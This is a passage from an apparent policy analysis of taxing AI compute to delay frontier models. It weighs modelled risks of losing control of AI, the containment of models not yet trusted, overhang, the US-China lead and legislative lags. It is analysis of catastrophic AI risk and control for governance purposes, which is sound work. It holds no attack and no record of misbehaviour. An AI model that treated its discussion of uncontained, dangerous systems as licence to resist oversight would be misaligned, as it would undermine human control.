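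A government might also promise to keep the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling, which can require pausing later than the date that minimises total risk. In the last case in the table, with a ceiling of 0.15 a month, only a pause starting between months 13.5 and 15.8 keeps the hazard below it. An earlier pause leaves the final models too dangerous, because research is still relatively unproductive and much of the knowledge fades. A later pause starts after the hazard has exceeded the ceiling.

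### What customers give up

Customers get less compute while safety research takes a larger share, and they get better models later. Gan combines these two losses in an index of the value of AI services. The index has diminishing returns, so halving customers' compute reduces the value by less than half.

Under the cheapest policy of its type that keeps the monthly hazard below 0.049, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research for 7.5 months, then follows its original development path 7.5 months late. Because its stock of compute has grown by then, capability research needs only 21 percent of it instead of 50, which leaves 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. The catastrophe risk falls to 8 percent. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years, but 4.1 percent over five years.

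A more cautious policy spends a full year on safety research and then gives safety all the compute that development does not need. It lowers the risk to 2 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of five-year value. If the path takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, they lose 43 percent. The five-year losses look small in the 18-month scenario mainly because services are worth far more in the later years, after the policy has ended.

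Gan doesn't weigh these losses against the reduction in risk. As a rough comparison, the earlier estimate based on Jones's figures implies that a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.15 percentage points. The first month of delay in Gan's scenario lowers the chance of losing control by about 3 points, or by 0.4 points if the full-speed risk is only 5 percent. That month is worthwhile in both cases if safety research is as productive as Gan's fit assumes and losing control is about as bad as extinction.

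### The argument for saving delay until later

The AI Futures Project, whose judgments Gan uses, would prefer most of the delay to come late in AI development. It argues that moving too fast is most dangerous then, and that AI systems will also be capable enough to help with alignment and with governing themselves. It therefore criticises rules that hold capability research to a constant share of compute, because most of the delay they cause comes while models are still relatively weak.

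Gan simulated two rules that allow a direct test of this view. The first fixes capability research at 7.7 percent of compute and safety research at 25 percent from the first day. The second leaves the laboratory alone until the hazard reaches a ceiling, then slows development just enough to keep the hazard at that ceiling. Each rule delays some milestone by at most a year. The table shows how many percentage points each rule cuts from the 75 percent risk.

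| Assumption about safety research | Slow throughout | Slow when the hazard reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 58.6 | 10.5 |
| Half as productive | 34.7 | risk rises by 20.8 |
| Three times as productive by the end | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| Half of early knowledge loses its value | 47.2 | risk rises by 1.9 |
| More productive as total compute grows | 70.9 | 73.7 |

Slowing late does 2 or 3 points better than slowing early when safety research becomes much more productive, and around 50 points worse when it does not. A government unsure which case it faces should prefer to slow down early. The comparison slightly favors the early rule, because Gan did not look for the best version of the late rule and the early rule starts with five times the usual safety compute.

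In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more detailed case for late delay. Once the dangerous system exists, researchers can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use its help, whereas before then they can only study its predecessors and guess which methods will still work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months after the system exists, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to reach the dangerous capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases it's even worth speeding up the early phase to reach the pause sooner.

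Bostrom also counts the people who die during a delay, which Gan does not. He considers only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will die of ordinary causes unless advanced AI transforms medicine. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without advanced AI, so roughly 0.2 percent of them die in each month of delay. These deaths are why he wants to keep the total delay short, but they do little to weaken the case for the first months of delay in Gan's scenario. If the chance of a good outcome is 25 percent, a month is worth waiting if it raises that chance to about 25.05 percent, and in Gan's scenario the first month raises it to 28 percent. An online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that Bostrom set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk.

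The two models give different results for late pauses mostly because they rest on different assumptions about containment. Bostrom's main calculations place the danger at launch, so a laboratory can hold a finished system for months and learn from it. In Gan's formula, this means w is close to zero, m is high and all the danger is still ahead, which makes a late pause very valuable. In Gan's scenario, the final model is already in use and its state hazard is 0.6 a month, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe each month. Late delay is therefore the best or the worst kind, depending on whether a laboratory can safely contain a model it does not yet trust.

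A tax on training could not bring about Bostrom's pause, because the laboratory would already have trained the system and paid the tax.

### Whether faster progress can lower total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that halting technological growth is not always safe, because if dangerous technologies already exist, each extra year at the current level adds risk. Suppose a society faces a 0.1 percent risk of destruction every year until it invents a technology that removes the danger. The total risk is about 10 percent if the invention takes 100 years and about 5 percent if it takes 50. Faster growth can also make people rich enough to spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

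They also allow for transition risk, their term for Gan's step hazard. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that merely doing the same risky experiments sooner leaves the total transition risk unchanged. If the danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, though, faster growth adds risk. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

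This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a levy that delays AI by a few months is a much smaller intervention. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make their claim about a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technologies speed up together. A compute levy slows AI in particular, though it would also slow any protective technology that AI would have helped to invent.

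In Gan's formula, their point increases w, because people still face other dangers during a delay. If those dangers came to 1 percent a year and advanced AI would end them all, w would rise by about 0.0008 a month. That is small compared with 0.117, and smaller than the 0.004 that an early month is worth if the full-speed risk is only 5 percent. Speed is the better choice if safety research achieves almost nothing during the delay, or if current AI models are the main danger.

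### From a pause to a levy

Gan studies direct rules on how a laboratory uses its compute, and does not model a tax. A tax differs because it slows capability research without stopping it, and it lets the laboratory choose how to use the freed compute. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), on competition between laboratories, has a similar result for rules that slow all of them together. At a given capability level, such a rule shifts compute from capability research to serving customers. Each laboratory also counts only its own share of the danger, so it has less reason to spend the freed compute on safety.

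Suppose a 100 percent levy halves the compute used for capability research along the whole path, as it would with an elasticity of 1 if laboratories bore the full charge. Under Gan's equations, the path then takes 22.1 months instead of 18. In the model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute. The risk depends heavily on how that share changes.

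| Effect of the levy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No levy | 75 percent |
| Halves both capability research and safety research | 75 percent |
| Halves capability research, freed compute goes to customers | 66 percent |
| Halves capability research, freed compute goes to safety research | 29 percent |

A levy that falls equally on safety research barely lowers the risk. The laboratory arrives four months later with hardly more safety knowledge than it would have had without the levy, and the longer exposure to state hazard cancels most of the gain. If safety research is exempt, the delay lowers the risk by about 9 percentage points, and moving the freed compute into safety research lowers it by another 37. If safety research produced no knowledge, the levy would raise the risk from 75 to about 77 percent.

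In the same equations, about three of the four months of delay come in the first quarter of the capability range, because growth in compute offsets much of the later loss. A constant levy therefore causes mostly early delay. The AI Futures Project dislikes this feature of constant compute shares, but early delay is better in Gan's base case. A government that wanted more delay near the end of the range would need a rising rate.

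All of this begins at Automated Coder, which the median forecasts of the AI Futures Project's members place between 2027 and 2030. The scenario does not estimate the value of delay before then, but the formula gives some guidance. Today's models add little state hazard and all of the danger is still ahead, so a month of delay lowers risk as long as safety research produces anything that remains useful. If research on today's models is a quarter as effective against later hazard, a month is worth about 0.03 instead of 0.117. Delaying now would still improve safety, but it would be a poor use of the time if a country can delay for only a limited period before its rivals catch up.

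The AI Futures Project's members are all confident that strong restraint should begin around the Automated Coder milestone, but they disagree about starting it now. Some think that would be clearly good, and others think it would be neutral or weakly good. They agree on trying moderate measures immediately, in particular a rule that companies spend at least 5 to 20 percent of their compute on safety research. They list taxes among the possible instruments but do not develop a tax proposal.

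### Spending the revenue on safety research

Even a small levy can pay for a useful amount of safety research. In Gan's scenario, capability research takes 50 percent of compute and safety research 5 percent. A 10 percent levy on capability research would raise enough to buy about 4.5 percent of all compute, nearly doubling the safety share. By the same calculation as before, the delay alone would lower the catastrophe risk from 75 to 74 percent, and adding the extra research would lower it to about 64 percent. This assumes that laboratories bear the levy and that the research it funds is as productive as their own safety work.

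The gain would probably be smaller in practice. Researchers outside the laboratories need access to the most advanced models, which money alone does not provide. There may also be too few people with good ideas for using the compute. Even so, the main purpose of a low rate is to raise revenue, which matters much more than the two weeks or so by which the rate delays the frontier.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that extra safety research should come early. If customers give up enough compute to raise the safety share to 14.8 percent throughout, the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent. If they give up the same total value of services but most of the extra research happens near the start, the risk falls to 51 percent. Capability research keeps its usual share in both cases, so models arrive on their original dates. Early research works better because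 the knowledge it produces protects against everything that follows, and because customers lose less when models are weak and compute is scarce.

Delaying later lowers risk more than delaying early only if safety research becomes productive fast enough. In Gan's calibration, its productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the path. The result also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the absolute amount. If the same share produces more learning as the total stock of compute grows, one of the reasons for delaying early disappears.

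The second paper also bears on what to tax. A levy on capability research provides compute for safety but slows development, while a tax on the services companies sell takes that compute from customers. With Gan's main settings, capability research is the better source if it uses more than 64 percent of compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. Anthropic's accounts show that paying customers received at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent includes free users and internal use as well as research, so it supports taxing research but doesn't establish that research exceeds the 64 percent threshold. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research in 2025, which would favour taking the compute from customers.

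Gan points out that Jones ends a 2025 paper on AI safety spending by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the main type of AI chip, should fund safety research. That question remains open under current voluntary commitments. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 requires monitoring and audits but sets aside no compute for safety. Anthropic estimated from one week of records that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety.

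An exemption for safety research would avoid the need to collect and spend money, but it would also tempt companies to label capability work as safety research. Some research does serve both purposes. In Gan's first paper, if a fifth of safety compute also advances capability, a year-long pause that moves research compute into safety lowers the risk by 49 points instead of 55.

To deter companies from relabelling capability research as safety research, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring them to publish the code and results of research that counts towards a safety minimum, with limited exceptions that outside auditors approve. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. A levy could exempt research on the same terms. However, companies may keep their most advanced methods out of work they must publish,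 which would make the safety research less relevant to the models that most need it. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it to 25 percent once the rule works.

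## Whether later catch-up or rivals undo early restraint

An early levy helps only if some of the delay it causes remains when models become dangerous. Laboratories might catch up as soon as the levy ends. Foreign rivals might also overtake the laboratories that pay it and build the dangerous model instead.

### How progress resumes

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its training run uses 125 times the compute of today's largest. If the compute in the largest run grows fivefold each year, that run takes place in three years. Suppose also that a 100 percent levy starts today and halves the compute in every frontier run until a new legislature repeals it after two years. The largest run then uses 12.5 times today's compute instead of 25 times.

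If growth then resumes at its old rate, the dangerous run still comes 5 months late. If laboratories instead double the size of their next run and return to the path they would have followed without the levy, the dangerous run comes on its original date. Such a jump requires many chips at short notice. Chips that accumulate during restraint and make the jump possible are called a hardware overhang.

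A jump also leaves less time to react to a warning. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the first model to show clear warning signs uses a tenth as much training compute as the dangerous one.

| What happens to the levy | Warning model | Dangerous model | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | Month 19 | Month 36 | 17 |
| Levy stays in force | Month 24 | Month 41 | 17 |
| Repealed, growth resumes at the old rate | Month 24 | Month 41 | 17 |
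| Repealed, laboratories regain half the loss | Month 24 | Month 39 | 15 |
| Repealed, laboratories regain all of it | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 |

With full catch-up, the levy leaves the government worse off, because it has five months less between warning and danger than it would have had without it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, makes this objection to six-month training pauses. Preparation helps most in a "critical window" just before dangerous capabilities, and a pause that ends before the window opens adds no time inside it. The remedy is to keep the slowdown in place until AI has passed through the window. Catch-up does no harm if the levy outlasts the danger, so the objection applies to levies that a later government is likely to repeal.

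Full catch-up is unlikely, though. Laboratories learn from each large run how to do the next, and a laboratory that skipped a size would probably waste some of the compute in its first attempt. Restraint may also slow the search for better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiments that need compute. In its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. If that is right, laboratories under a levy on all research compute would miss discoveries that they could not quickly make later by adding chips. The paper calls its assumption contestable because it rules out AI that keeps improving its own software without more compute.

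### What each levy leaves behind

A levy on training runs leaves the chips available. Their owners rent them to companies that serve customers, and can rent them back to laboratories within days of a repeal. If the levy covers only the final run of each model, algorithms also keep improving at nearly their old pace, so laboratories have both the hardware and the methods for a large jump when the levy ends.

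A charge on chips or data centres slows the growth of the stock itself. If the stock would triple each year without a charge but doubles each year with one, after two years it has grown fourfold instead of ninefold. Repealing the charge does not replace the missing chips at once, and if the stock goes back to tripling each year, it stays about 9 months behind its old path. But such a charge takes effect slowly, so a government that expects to hold power for only two years might get very little out of it.

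The rate can also come down gradually. Ending a 100 percent levy in one day allows frontier compute to double at once. Phasing it out over three years spreads the doubling across those years, so frontier compute grows about 6.3-fold a year during the phase-out instead of fivefold.

A levy generally creates less overhang than a pause. Freezing run sizes for a year leaves the largest runs at a fifth of the size they would otherwise have reached, while a constant 100 percent levy leaves them at half, however long it lasts. An essay by felipecalerof argues that a tax relieves pressure because companies become willing to pay more over time. The drawback is that the tax then restrains them less. The essay proposes a progressive tax on research compute beneath a hard cap, with a separate limit on single training runs as a backstop.

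Overhang makes restraint harder to enforce even while the restraint is still in place. As chips and algorithms improve, exceeding the permitted level gets cheaper, more organisations can do it, and the gain from cheating grows. The AI Futures Project describes compute that an international agreement has kept away from capability research as "dry tinder", because it could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The group is less worried about this under domestic rules, which it expects to be short-lived.

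### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent case gives some idea of how little of a delay can last. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company wanted to strengthen security and alignment, and no safety incident prompted the decision.

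The next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the delay.

So little of the delay remains mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep running experiments, finding better algorithms and improving existing models. According to felipecalerof, final training runs take only about 10 percent of research and development compute. If progress depended equally on all of that compute, stopping a tenth of it for 42 days would delay progress by about 4 days. This crude estimate is close to the model's result. Anthropic can also apply what it learns in the meantime to the January run.

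By the formula used earlier, a 20 percent levy would delay a run of a given size by about six weeks. The Anthropic estimate suggests that a levy on final runs alone might also delay dangerous capabilities by only days. This adds to the case for taxing research compute as a whole.

Restraint that applies again to each new model is much more effective. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Each wait delays the model's help in building its successor, so the lost time adds up.

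Outsiders cannot check the six weeks, whereas a levy would at least leave tax records. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one.

### Rising spending and peak spending

A common argument against early restraint is that larger training runs now would make the later transition gentler. If companies have already spent as much as they can, no overhang is left and progress has to be gradual. In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) accepts this argument for only one phase of AI development. In the "ramp-up" phase, training runs grow because companies spend more and each dollar buys more compute. In the "ramped up" phase, spending has reached the most the leading company will pay, and runs grow almost entirely because hardware gets cheaper.

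At the recent growth rates that Epoch AI gives for spending and hardware, compute grows tenfold in 17 months during the ramp-up. In the slow phase, with hardware improvement alone, the same increase takes nearly six years. If transformative AI needs so much compute that it can only arrive in the slow phase, reaching that phase early does make compute grow more slowly as transformative AI approaches. If it arrives during the ramp-up, faster spending now only makes it arrive sooner. Gloor concludes that opponents of early restraint must either be confident that transformative AI is far off or accept a worse outcome if it is near in exchange for a better one if it is not.

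Three years later, spending is still rising fast, though it cannot do so for long. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill is nearly $10 billion a quarter. If it grew 3.5-fold annually, it would reach about $1.7 trillion a year by late 2029. The ramp-up therefore probably ends within a few years, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for Automated Coder fall between 2027 and 2030. Nobody can say which will come first, so Gloor's argument is still unresolved.

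A levy also causes a longer delay once a laboratory's budget has stopped growing. A 100 percent levy halves the compute that the budget buys, and hardware progress then takes 21 months to make up the loss. During the ramp-up, making up the loss takes 5 months. A government that expected danger only after budgets peaked could wait until then, when the same levy would have a much larger effect. It would also have to be more careful about repeal, which would give laboratories the equivalent of 21 months of hardware progress at once.

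Gloor argues for acting anyway because slowing down too late could be impossible to correct, while slowing down too early might still turn out fine. If transformative AI is more than a decade away, it matters little if some companies evade the rules in the meantime, because their models cannot yet do catastrophic damage. This argument is persuasive about the danger, but it leaves out what people would lose if useful models were delayed for a decade, and the possibility that early restraint uses up something a country will need later.

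### Saving a lead for later

That last possibility is central to an argument by Zach Stein-Perlman, whom Gloor cites. A leading laboratory can slow down only while its lead lasts. If all the leading laboratories slow down now, they delay dangerous AI a little and let others come closer. When models are nearly dangerous and each month matters more, the former leaders can no longer slow down without letting others set the pace. Stein-Perlman wants laboratories to coordinate during this late "crunch time" instead. By the same reasoning, a short American moratorium is a mistake unless strong rules follow it, because it adds competitors and speeds up progress at a worse time.

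Gloor replies that people have to notice when crunch time begins, and that it might already have begun in 2023. Even with perfect limits on compute, algorithms would keep improving, so nobody could stay in crunch time indefinitely. Buying more time would mean starting before the danger was obvious. Gloor asks what specific signs the advocates of waiting are waiting for, and there is still no agreed answer. But Gloor thinks a short wait could be worthwhile if it produced much better rules.

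The two main objections to an early levy are that later catch-up erases the delay and that the levy wastes the laboratories' lead. Each can be partly true, but they cannot both be fully true. If laboratories can jump back to their old path after a repeal, the levy leaves no lasting delay, but they also recover their lead. If they cannot jump back, they lose the lead, but the delay is real.

### The American lead over China

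Most estimates put Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated the gap at 6 to 7 months, based largely on Epoch AI's work. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American laboratories often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk guesses that the true lead is about two months longer. The AI Futures Project estimates 4 to 8 months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States cracks down on overseas chip rental and on distillation.

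The effect of an American levy depends on how much of China's progress comes from following the United States. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", a term from cycling. It includes distillation, buying training data after its price has fallen, copying published methods and stealing secrets. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The 13-month estimate is consistent with the fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute described earlier, at which a sixteenfold advantage amounts to a 12-month lead.

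These figures allow a rough calculation of two extreme cases. In the first, Chinese progress does not respond to what American laboratories do. In the second, Chinese laboratories follow 7 months behind the American ones until their own path, which runs 13.5 months behind the original American path, would take them further. They then switch to their own path.

| Delay to American models | Lead left if China is unaffected | Lead left if China follows |
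|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| 8 months | China leads by 1 month | 5.5 months |
| 13 months | China leads by 6 months | Half a month |

A 100 percent levy on research and training, which delays models by 3 to 5 months, therefore leaves the United States ahead in both cases, though only barely if China is unaffected. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, which is close to the second case. ChinaTalk, whose view falls between the two cases, expects limits on compute or on automated research to shrink the lead but not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models would probably preserve the real gap, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to learn from.

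Distilling American models may be getting harder. American laboratories now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic reports early evidence that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, the American lead over China grows towards 13 months. That would leave more room for the delay a levy causes, but the levy would no longer slow China down as well.

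Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one, which Parrack estimates makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could therefore slow down, give up part of its lead, and still match China's pace later with a fraction of its own chips. Parrack adds that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model, and that slower development gives laboratories time to improve security.

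The per-laboratory ratio fits poorly with the Institute for Progress's sixteenfold figure, presumably because the estimates count different companies and chips, so both should be treated as rough. The argument still matters for the choice of what to tax. Chips that a levy leaves in place are a danger if a careless government repeals it, but they also let the country speed up again if China gets close. A levy that shrinks the stock of chips removes both the danger and the ability to speed up. A government worried mainly about China therefore has more reason to tax research and training than data centres.

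Saving the lead for later poses a political problem. Amodei has written that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. Stein-Perlman's plan works only if a government eventually uses the lead to slow down.

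A few months may be too little time. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which is far longer than any American lead and would therefore require an agreement with China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and proposes threatening trade restrictions to get a mutual one.

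### Whether competitors would slow down too

In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed. Safety advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a hazard of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm earns more as its own models improve, at a rate α, and less as its rival's improve, at a rate β. Both do better by keeping level with safety than by racing when

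hazard > (1 − g) × (α − β)

The right side is the extra growth in profits from racing. If profits grow 10 percent a year when both firms race, and safety moves at half speed, the hazard has to exceed 5 percent a year.

The model covers only equilibria in which firms respond to nothing but the current state of the race. At low hazards, racing is the only such equilibrium. At high hazards, holding back is stable and racing is not. At hazards in between, both are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. A law could do the most good in this middle range, because it might move both firms from racing to restraint, and neither would then want to go back. However, the model leaves out the cost of development, so it does not show whether a levy would be enough.

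Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model's cautious equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and only then do both firms hold back. If the same holds for countries, a leading country that slows down alone could lose its lead before its rival slows down too. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds. The reports on training compute that a levy requires could shorten the time that capabilities stay hidden.

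Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more competitors, more of the industry's resources go into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. When the number of firms exceeds a critical number, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether this makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. By this logic, a levy that reduces each firm's resources would reliably delay AGI but might not make it safer, and its effect on safety could reverse if a few firms merged or left.

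### Training abroad and charges at the border

A laboratory can also avoid a national levy by training in another country. Chinese companies already train abroad on a large scale to get round American chip controls. Compute rented abroad makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply, according to Institute for Progress figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. New American rules have made this much harder, and Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Their operators could welcome an American laboratory seeking to avoid a levy.

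Relocation would be limited at first because existing data centres cannot move and few places abroad have enough chips for a frontier run. Over several years, however, companies could build new data centres in untaxed countries. A levy on data centres would be the most vulnerable to this kind of avoidance, and it would also push abroad the compute that Parrack considers America's main advantage.

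Countries with a carbon price face a similar problem with imported steel, and they can charge the importer for the emissions from making it. A border charge on AI would apply to the compute used to train a model when a company starts selling access to it in the country. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, $50 million per 10^26 FLOP, the charge for a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would be $250 million, wherever its developer had trained it.

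The charge would be hard to collect. Customs officers cannot tell from a finished model how many FLOP went into training it, and a foreign developer has a strong incentive to underreport the number. Anyone can download an open model without buying it, so there would be no sale to charge. A laboratory that trained a model abroad and used it only for its own research would owe nothing because it never sold the model, even if that use was dangerous.

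Taxing companies on all the research and training compute they use worldwide would close most of these gaps for domestic laboratories. They could avoid the tax only by moving the whole company, which is much harder than renting a data centre in Malaysia. Foreign laboratories would still pay nothing for training outside the country, so a border charge would be useful mainly against them.

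## How long a levy takes to enact and where a trigger must be set

Laboratories keep scaling up their training runs while a legislature debates a tax on them, so the longer a levy takes to enact, the earlier work on it has to start. Governments have introduced some new taxes within weeks and taken years over others, and much depends on whether officials already measure what they want to tax.

### Four stages of delay

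Before a levy has any effect, people have to recognise a problem, a legislature has to pass a law, officials have to prepare to collect the money, and companies have to change what they do.

Recognising a problem can take years, even when it is as visible as data-centre construction. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff date the current data-centre boom to the end of 2023 and published their plan to tax it in August 2026, 31 months later. Dangerous AI abilities are harder to see than data centres, although tests for them could speed up recognition.

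The European Union's carbon market shows how long the next two stages can take when the tax base is new. The European Commission published a discussion paper on emissions trading in March 2000 and proposed a law in October 2001. The law passed 24 months later, and trading began 14 months after that, in January 2005. Even then, governments had handed out permits without reliable figures on each factory's emissions. The first audited figures, in spring 2006, showed that companies held more permits than they needed. The price fell by more than half within weeks, and by the end of 2007 those permits were almost worthless.

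American tax changes usually start sooner. *Empirical Evidence on the Aggregate Effects of Anticipated and Unanticipated U.S. Tax Policy Shocks* (Mertens and Ravn, 2010) covers 70 federal tax changes from 35 laws passed since the Second World War. About half took effect within 90 days of the president's signature, many of them within 30. The median delay for the rest was 18 months, and parts of a 1983 Social Security law did not start until 1990.

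The 18 months mostly reflect the timing Congress chose, not the time officials needed to prepare. Congress often phases in tax changes deliberately, as it did with Ronald Reagan's 1981 tax cut, which came in five steps. Changing the rate of an existing tax also takes much less preparation than starting to measure FLOP. Because Mertens and Ravn exclude tax changes that responded to current economic conditions, their figures are a poor guide to how fast Congress moves in an emergency.

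They also found that a surprise tax cut has its largest effect on investment about two and a half years later. Companies would probably respond at a similar pace to a levy on all compute, which acts mainly through new data centres, while a levy on training alone could work within months.

| Stage | Case | Months | Growth in frontier compute in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | US data-centre boom to Senate staff's tax plan | 31 | 64-fold |
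| Passing a law | EU carbon market, proposal to law | 24 | 25-fold |
| Preparing to collect | EU carbon market, law to start | 14 | 6.5-fold |
| Preparing to collect | US tax changes with a delayed start (median) | 18 | 11-fold |
| Companies responding | US investment after a surprise tax cut, to its peak | 30 | 56-fold |

Adding up these rows would overstate the total lag, because officials can prepare while legislators debate, and companies may respond before the first payment is due.

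### The American proposals

The most prominent federal proposal comes from Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee from January 2027. His staff's white paper proposed an excise on data-centre operators' gross receipts, at a "low single-digit rate", to help workers and communities burdened by the boom. The tax would exempt small in-house computing departments. For all but the largest companies, it would also exempt the share of each data centre's equipment that dates from before 2024. By 20 November he had a draft bill, but the rate was still undecided.

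Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10 percent excise tax on data-centre revenue, according to Mayer Brown. Even if laboratories bore the full cost, the tax would delay training runs by only about three weeks, or by four or five days if chips were as scarce as in the earlier example.

Senator Bernie Moreno's bill is meant instead to stop states and towns from subsidising data centres. It would tax any tax break or other incentive they give at 100 percent. "I don't want a single taxpayer dollar going to support these data centers," Moreno said, as quoted in *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide* (Staver, 2026). A data centre with no subsidy would owe nothing, however large its training runs. If the bill worked as intended, states and towns would stop offering subsidies and the tax would raise no money.

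Virginia's tax is the only one of these measures in force. Since 1 July 2026, data centres in the state have paid 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, whether they buy their electricity or generate it themselves, according to Techstrong IT. The tax is meant to make the industry contribute to the energy costs it causes. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so the tax adds about 1.5 cents to an hour that rents for $2.74. If laboratories paid all of that, it would delay their training runs by about a day. Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest. Such a cap would defeat the purpose of a levy meant to slow growth, because once collections reach it, the industry as a whole pays nothing more for using more electricity.

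Virginia's tax is more useful here for how quickly it was enacted than for its size. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) reports that on 16 June the state Senate's finance committee was still proposing a fee on data centres' diesel generators. The electricity tax took effect 15 days later. Lawmakers had argued about data centres for months and had to agree on a budget by 30 June. They also chose to tax electricity, which meters already measured.

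A bill in the House of Representatives comes closest to a levy with a trigger. It would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever gives the higher tax. The rates would start at 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on revenue while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and would rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The money would pay for jobs in building, child care and similar work. The bill's sponsors, led by Representative Greg Casar, want the programme to grow as the need for it grows.

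None of these measures singles out frontier training. The Wyden and Gallego proposals would tax a training run and a film-streaming service at the same rate if they brought the data centre the same revenue, and Casar's would tax sales. Senator Mark Warner's bill, which would deny data centres a tax deduction, does distinguish AI from other computing. But according to the Tax Foundation, it would count any data centre that devotes at least 20 percent of its use to developing or running AI, so it does not separate training from serving customers.

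The next Congress opens in January with Democratic majorities in both chambers, and its members will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed. Public opinion favours these bills. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports that voters chose to limit data centres in 52 of 53 local votes. The law firm expects Senate Democrats to need four or five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and thinks they could more easily agree to end tax breaks than to create a new excise. Mayer Brown considers a stand-alone tax unlikely to pass. It thinks a tax would have a better chance as part of a highway bill that needs over $100 billion in new revenue, or as part of the vote to raise the federal debt limit in the second half of 2027.

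If an excise passed in late 2027 and took effect in January 2028, that would be four years after the boom began. At the recent rate, frontier compute grows 625-fold in four years.

### How far below the danger to start

Let D be the training compute of the first dangerous model, L the policy lag in years and g the yearly growth of frontier compute. To have a levy in force when a run of size D begins, legislators have to start work when the largest run reaches

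D / g^L

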